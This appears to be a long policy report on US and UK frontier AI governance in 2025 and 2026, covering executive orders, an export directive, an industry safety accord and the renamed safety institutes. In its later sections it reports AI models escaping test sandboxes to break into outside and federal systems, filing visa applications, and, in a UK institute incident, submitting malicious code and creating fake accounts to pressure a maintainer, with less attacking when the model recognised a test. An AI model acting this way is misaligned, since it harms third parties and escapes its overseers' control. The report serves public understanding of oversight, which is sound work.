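### Revoked on the first day, replaced on the fourth

Trump had promised to repeal the order, and he did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order listed 59th. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

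The White House explained the revocation three days later, when Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). The administration argued that the old requirements would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead. It also wanted AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a complaint about the sections of Biden's order on equity and civil rights.

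The reporting duties hardly support the charge of heavy burdens. If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, which is little for a firm that can afford a training run of that size. A stronger objection is that companies would have had to give the government some of their most valuable secrets, and a leak could have cost them far more than the paperwork.

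The replacement order required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden rather than cancelling all of it. Officials had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). They had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

The order was revoked just as AI developers were beginning to train models above its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took more than that to train.

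### What ended, what continued and what others copied

Some parts of the order ended at once or lost their basis:

- the duty to report on the training, security and red-team results of models above the thresholds;
- the duty to report large computing clusters;
- the plan for quarterly reports to Commerce;
- the instruction to make cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs.

The Trump administration kept other work going under a new name or in a new form:

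- The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued to test frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The White House budget office replaced the two memoranda on federal use of AI in April 2025, so agencies still had rules to follow.
- Some of the tasks that Trump gave agencies in June 2026 resemble those in Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

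State lawmakers took up several of the order's ideas:

- The compute thresholds in many state bills were inspired by the order, according to CSIS. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both used 10^26.
- State bills cover much the same dangers as the order's definition, though lawmakers had other sources for these too.
- Most state bills also require developers to protect model weights, which under the order they only had to report on.

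The compute threshold has lasted longer in state law than it did in federal policy, but the states adopted the number without the federal process for updating it. Biden had directed the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, while changing the threshold in California's SB 53 requires a new act of the legislature. This difference matters more as developers learn to build better models with less compute.

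The states also changed who gets the information. Under the order, companies reported to the Commerce Department in confidence, so outsiders could not have used the reports to judge a company. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, which researchers and journalists can examine, though the published versions may leave out the most sensitive details.

### The AI Action Plan

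In July 2025 the White House published the plan Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan*. Much of it is about removing obstacles for AI companies. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes the revocation of Biden's order as an early step in the same effort. The plan encourages developers to release models whose weights anyone can download. It also recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds, and limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. In December 2025 Trump followed this with an order against state AI laws.

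The same plan has a section on keeping the government "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". It acknowledges that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with weapons. CAISI was to evaluate these risks with developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST and other agencies were to prioritize recruitment. The plan also calls for research into how models work internally and how people can control them.

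People who disagreed about regulation welcomed these passages. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) listed the evaluation section first among the plan's promising proposals. A year earlier, Bullock had recommended the Defense Production Act as a tool for oversight. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also approved of the section in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Government testing had more political support than government rules, which helps explain why the testing body outlasted the order.

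The plan was much weaker than Biden's order, however. The order required covered developers to give the government their red-team results, while the plan would have officials ask for cooperation, which companies could legally refuse. By mid-2026, CSIS had found few details of how the administration meant to carry out the safety proposals. By the tests of maturity set out earlier, the federal government kept some technical capacity between January and July 2025, but its policy lost binding force.

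### Why the order was so easy to undo

An executive order let Biden act faster than Congress, which passed no frontier AI law between 2023 and 2026. His survey reached companies within three months of the order. But a successor who opposed the order could withdraw it in a day, and nothing in it could prevent that. No statute required frontier developers to report to the government, so Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial production.

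Finishing the Commerce rule would have protected it only a little. An agency usually has to take public comment again before it can repeal a final rule, but it can stop enforcing one much sooner. Commerce had already issued another Biden rule, on the export of AI technology, as an interim final rule when it announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce it. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the details.

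The power to demand reports survived. Commerce had issued its survey under authority delegated by an older executive order, which Trump did not revoke on 20 January. A later administration could therefore try to send the survey again without a new AI law, though it would face Mehra's objection in court. It would also need Congress to keep the Defense Production Act in force. As of August 2026, most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September.

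## Why did the US government return to testing frontier models in 2026?

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal AI rule required frontier developers to show the government anything about a new model, though officials continued to test models by agreement with developers. Two developments in 2026 brought the White House back to the subject. In the spring, Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Over the summer, leading developers disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gained access to other organisations' computer systems.

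### Mythos and a postponed order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. This gave defenders time to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had a similarly capable tool for breaking in. Anthropic made the decision itself, since no federal AI rule gave officials a say over who received a new model or when.

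Cyber risk was easier for this administration to take up than other kinds of AI risk. Officials could worry about a tool that could break into a bank's computers without believing forecasts about machines escaping human control. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already listed cyberattacks among the dangers of the most powerful systems, so an order on the subject partly continued existing policy.

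Trump was due to sign such an order on 21 May 2026, but the White House pulled it that day. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, according to Pompilio's note for the legal site Lawfare, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

Earlier drafts of the executive order asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before its release, while the signed order asks for up to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed version as friendlier to business. A 90-day wait could seriously hurt a developer if a competitor was about to release a similar model. If the leaked draft already had the shorter period, the twelve-day postponement changed almost nothing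 in the text.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. Trump told the agencies responsible for military, intelligence and civilian networks to make cyber defence a priority within 30 days, a deadline the Congressional Research Service gives as 2 July. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and decide which to repair first. Officials were also to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

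The part about testing takes up less than a page. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. It sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
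3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government has to protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

This sequence resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos, but it adds the government as the first outside user and as an adviser on who should use the model next. Trump's order doesn't name Anthropic or Mythos, but the resemblance and the timing suggest that Mythos shaped it.

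The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government only a weekend with its model would still comply with the terms. The period also ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. A developer that releases in stages could therefore give officials more time by letting them keep examining the model while the partners use it.

Developers don't have to take part. Trump added a clause saying that nothing in the testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also makes no provision for a bad result, so NSA testers could not use it to stop the release of a model they found to be alarmingly good at hacking into power stations.

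The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security lead the work. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses the public testing body CAISI, has only a consulting role. This arrangement gives the work to people who know a lot about attacking and defending networks, but also moves it towards agencies that publish little about what they do.

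### Compared with the 2023 order

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, until Commerce revised the figures | Above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Who applies the test | The company, from a published number | The NSA director |
| Dangers in view | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
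| What the developer must do | Report on training, security and red-team results | Nothing |
| What the government can receive | The company's account of its own tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order disclaims any licensing |
| Legal basis for demands on companies | Defense Production Act | None needed, as it makes no demands |

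Trump's order is more ambitious than the earlier one on technical capacity, and it has two advantages. Its threshold is based on what a model can do, so the order can cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations. It also gives officials access to the model, so they can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's summary.

It is far less binding, and it is also narrower. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that had learned to deceive its testers, unless the model was also good at cyber operations. Because the threshold is secret, companies can't work out in advance whether a model is covered, but they can ask.

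In the Scientific American article *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) described the order as a sharp turn. That is a fair description of the government's interest in examining models, and its request for early access was notable because the White House had promised to leave the industry alone. But the order changed much less about what companies have to do. In its opening section, Trump still took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers.

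### Two models switched off for eighteen days

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger instrument, an export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The government withdrew the directive on 30 June.

Export controls on commercial technology rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch require a licence before a company exports technology with military uses. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company with millions of online users can't easily sort them by nationality at short notice, which probably explains why a rule about foreigners would lead to a shutdown for everyone.

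The Act is also quick to use. Commerce can notify a single company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual public comment period and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but that takes time, and the company earns nothing from a model while it is switched off.

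Trump's refusal to create a licensing system did not prevent this. The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 covers only the testing section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. That authority includes export control, a licensing system that Congress had created years earlier. The order and the directive were therefore formally compatible, though a developer who had read the order would hardly have expected the directive.

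The national security case for controlling such models is serious. A tool that finds unknown vulnerabilities is as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as to the company whose software has the flaw, and a defender may need weeks to repair a flaw that an attacker can exploit in hours. Someone who accepts that case might still ask why the government acted against one developer by individual directive. Biden's export rule of January 2025 had set a published threshold for controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

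Critics saw the directive as leverage over Anthropic, which had poor relations with the administration. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026, Axios) calls the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. The directive's withdrawal after eighteen days fits the critics' reading, since a danger grave enough to justify a shutdown would not usually disappear so quickly. But the timing alone can't confirm it, because it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that officials acted in a hurry and then accepted safeguards or found that the disruption outweighed the risk.

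Either way, the directive changed what "voluntary" meant. The government inviting developers to share their models had just shown, in June, that it could take a model off the market, and a company deciding whether to accept would have had that in mind.

### The August framework

The 60 days that Trump had allowed for the testing process ended on Saturday, 1 August. Officials finalised the framework on Monday, 3 August, but did not publish it, and the order had not required them to.

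The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Publishing the test problems would show attackers which techniques officials consider most dangerous. Developers could also train their models on the published problems, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores less meaningful.

Those reasons apply much less to the procedures. The government could tell companies and the public how officials protect the models they test, what form their findings take, and who settles disagreements over release, without revealing any test questions. The Commerce Department published its draft of Biden's reporting rule and took public comments on it, but nobody outside government and the companies had the same chance to object to the 2026 framework.

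Secrecy also makes the framework easy to abandon. If a later president stopped asking for models, or the NSA let its benchmark fall out of date, outsiders would have no public commitment to compare with what the government was doing.

### AI agents break into other organisations' systems

While officials were writing the framework, developers were dealing with models that escaped from tests of their hacking skills. These tests give a model practice targets to attack in an environment meant to be sealed, but in several of them the models reached real systems.

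Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed third parties' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond the test environment. Meta did so by 6 August, and Anthropic was still reporting new incidents on 10 September.

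Federal systems were among those affected. OpenAI agents accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to a September headline in Nextgov/FCW, which also published Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

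Executive Order 14409 did little about this kind of failure. It provides for government access at the end of a model's development, when the company is about to share it. The breaches happened earlier, during the companies' own tests, when no official was involved. The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so a developer whose model escapes from a careless test may not have broken it.

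The incidents also changed the argument about risk. In the spring, people had worried about what a criminal or a foreign state might do with a model like Mythos. By September, the developers had to explain attacks that their models had made on those systems without being instructed to. That is closer to the loss of control that the Bletchley signatories discussed in 2023, and it happened to some of the companies with the most experience of safety testing.

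### A new word for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order on terminology and an agreement with the heads of AI companies. The two documents have names that are easy to confuse. Neither imposed a legal duty on developers.

The White House's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve that term for a future AI far better than people at almost everything, so the official usage covers many systems that researchers would not call superintelligent. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

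This order only requires federal officials to use particular wording. If Congress later adopted the order's definition in a statute that imposed duties, that definition would determine which companies had to comply.

### The accord with six companies

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

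Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that goes through the document almost clause by clause, describes "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
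2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's breaches and applies during training, which Executive Order 14409 did not cover. It also covers biological and chemical risks again, after the June order left them out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps whether or not that happened.

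All six companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The accord provides for firmer checks than those commitments did, with an outside auditor and reports to independent directors. But it lacks the Seoul text's risk thresholds and its promise to hold back dangerous models, and the companies did not commit to publishing the auditors' findings. Some of the executives had talked beforehand about slowing the development of frontier AI or about the risk of losing control of it, but none of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development.

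The audits are also limited because auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could give a clean report to weak controls that worked as designed. Whether the accord improves safety will depend a good deal on the standards that the companies write together.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles reports that Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu sees the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation, made in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility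 for safety, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced who would lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became its chair. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department.

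The task force acted before it had formally met. According to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, which led to the group's first "action", Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, for the news site Semafor. The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, inadequate corrections or a failure to take responsibility. The demand for notification came without a new law. It was also new, because the accord's four layers had included no promise to notify the government of anything.

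At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, an event that Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, was the first to report. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The details come from Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, an article for The Next Web:

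- The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other technology with dangerous uses, and on "model control and accountability".
- Michael will build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

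By the White House's own account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The accord set no dates, so the task force met the six signatories on 3 December to agree on some. SpaceX now represented Musk's side. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company committed to.

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
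| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

The last item is less firm than the others, because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report. The timing is also slightly odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could turn out well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it could also leave them with nothing definite to assess for some time. The companies also did not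 agree on a date by which an audit must finish.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to what Semafor still called a nonbinding accord. A public date makes a broken promise easier to notice. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask which companies have named an auditor, whereas researchers had to search for evidence on the July 2023 commitments 17 months later.

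Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a company might be able to meet the deadline with an arrangement like Anthropic's with METR. The accord doesn't specify what the outsider can demand to see, or whether the outsider may publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

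### Oversight regained, or discretion without rules?

The federal government was better able to examine a frontier model in December 2026 than it had been a year earlier. It had ordered a benchmark for dangerous abilities, assigned the NSA to run the assessment and finished a procedure for early access. Companies also had to answer to the task force of senior officials. If oversight means that government officials examine models, the administration had regained some of it, and by testing models directly it had gone further than Biden's reporting requirement.

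By December 2026 the government had not restored the duty itself. A developer could decline to take part in the testing framework, ignore the accord and miss every deadline without violating any of the instruments Trump had signed since June.

Such a developer might still get into trouble, so the accord is only partly voluntary. An executive who signed a public promise of independent audits and then ignored it would run some risk of action by the FTC, whose chairman helps to lead the body that follows up the accord. The June directive showed that the government also has a much harsher power. But officials decide whether to use either power against a particular company. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call", as Pompilio notes, and the phrase describes the months that followed even better.

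Governing this way has some advantages while the technology is changing so quickly. Biden's compute threshold was a clear public rule, but it soon became outdated. The NSA can revise a classified benchmark as soon as a new technique appears. Officials who can telephone six chief executives may also get a dangerous model contained faster than a regulator who has to open a case.

This arrangement disadvantages everyone outside the discussions. A smaller developer can't tell from any public document how to avoid the treatment Anthropic got in June. Rivals and customers can't check whether officials are applying the same standard to a company the president likes and one he doesn't. Because oversight is discretionary, an administration could also stop overseeing the models without repealing anything.

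On balance, the government gained technical capacity but left most other matters to discretion. The incident-reporting system Michael is building will be the best evidence of whether this might change. If developers have to report by a fixed deadline, under a definition of an incident that they can read in advance, the United States will again have a federal rule for frontier models. If reporting depends on what a company thinks the task force would want to hear about, the visa case will remain the pattern, with officials complaining afterwards that a notice came too late.

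## What changed when the UK and US safety institutes were renamed?

Until the NSA took up its testing role in June 2026, the UK and US governments examined frontier models mainly through two small public bodies announced in the week of the Bletchley summit. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 and are now known as AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US. AISI has grown since then and still studies most of the same subjects. CAISI kept its core tests but took on a more commercial mission, and the White House began to sideline it in 2026.

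| | UK, at the start | UK, late 2026 | US, at the start | US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Science department | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harms to society including bias | The same without bias, plus crime | Risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them | Security risks, foreign models, competition with China |
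| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power over developers | None | None | None | None |

### The British institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge that June, the science department had, by his account, one full-time researcher on frontier AI. At Bletchley the government turned the taskforce into an institute to test advanced models, research how to make them safe, and share what it learned. The founding plan covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harms to society such as biased outputs. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical staff.

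Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, and the team's first subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

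Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects. Hogarth, still its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in the department, including a fund for technical ways to reduce discrimination, would deal with bias. AISI was to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle also wrote that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. So loss of control, the most speculative item in the founding plan, stayed within the institute's remit.

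The AI Security Institute's later work is broader than its new name suggests. It has published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, which is at least partly a study of harm to society. It has also compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones, and found that two recent Chinese models had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

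AISI has also gained money and staff. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Later that month, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The money was part of a Budget package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*.

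The AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and she has since become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness helps the institute's findings reach the person who decides policy quickly, but it also leaves the institute more exposed if a future prime minister dislikes them.

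### An accident and an investigation

AISI's work also covers risks that don't come from hostile states or criminals. In July 2026, the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

The institute published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario with changes to see what affected the model's behaviour. In one version, they told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested,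 so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

After establishing that the model could carry out the attack, AISI also investigated why a model would do something it could recognise as wrong. A body interested only in misuse could have skipped that question, which concerns alignment and therefore safety in the sense the founders had in mind. The episode is also an embarrassment for government testing, because an official test failed to keep a model away from a stranger's project. AISI deserves some credit for publishing the details.

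### The American institute

The Commerce Department put its institute inside NIST, which develops measurements and standards and has no regulatory power over AI companies. Under Biden, the institute's job was to define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. By the end of the year, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

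Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change of name on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) set out a plan that was less of a break than that remark implies. CAISI stayed in NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers. It would still test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

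Lutnick also gave CAISI new tasks. It was to assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and hostile influence, track other countries' progress in AI, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. He also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That instruction is sensible for cyberattacks, because a tester can watch a model break into a practice network. It is less helpful for loss of control, because a convincing demonstration might be an actual loss of control.

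By March 2026, commercial goals had become prominent in CAISI's mission. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad, followed by competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control in any of the five, although tests for weapons and cyber risks continued.

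CAISI has had much less money than AISI. Congress provided up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, and up to $10 million to expand CAISI in the budget for 2026. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. CAISI can borrow staff from the rest of NIST, but it also has more developers in its own country than AISI does.

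### Three more agreements

On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on joint research and testing before and after release. Developers may also provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers cannot easily tell how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, so they need these versions to find out what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get from it.

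MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. CAISI now had agreements with five developers, more than the Biden-era institute had, though Meta was the most obvious absence.

### The White House restricts CAISI

CAISI was losing standing in Washington while gaining partners. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The government had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In May the Commerce Department removed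 the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

The most serious restriction came in June. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account that officials were worried people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that they expected CAISI to continue its tests internally. Some officials thought the order had given others work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

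A Republican senator objected to the reported pause. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd was relying on the Journal's report, so the letter does not independently confirm the pause.

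The pause was partial or temporary. NIST has since published CAISI evaluations of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The evaluation of GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and that of GLM-5.3 came out in August. NIST has also published a joint study by CAISI and AISI. Both Z.ai evaluations are consistent with an exception for Chinese models, which would suit an administration that wants to show American models are better. CAISI can also test a model without anyone's permission if its weights are public. Outsiders depend on what the government and the companies choose to disclose about unreleased American models.

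In the autumn, after Trump's order on terminology, CAISI got its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with nearly the same words Lutnick used in 2025, but with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's publications under this name are closer to the original institute's work than the March focus areas were. One sets out practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which models had escaped over the summer. Another, a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something.

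### What neither institute can do

Neither AISI nor CAISI can delay a release, impose a fine, or order a company to hand over a model or fix a problem. The British government said at the outset that AISI was not a regulator, and Lutnick described CAISI's agreements as voluntary. The US government used export-control law, which CAISI does not administer, to force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

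There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since engineers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish their employer, and testers can change their methods quickly because no company has a legal right to challenge them. But it works worst in the cases that matter most, because a developer with an alarming result has the most reason to offer a short test, a late test or none. The institutes put pressure on such a developer mainly by publishing what they found, so the reported pause at CAISI mattered for more than publicity.

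In the speech, Narayan argued that laws are useless without expert institutions, using Britain's mills as an example. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in them, but these achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has the reverse problem, with many more experts than the first inspectorate had but no law for them to enforce.

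### The promised British bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July but did not list a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said legislation would come within a year, turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal duties, and make AISI an independent public body. None of this has happened, and the institute has moved further from independence, into the department closest to the prime minister.

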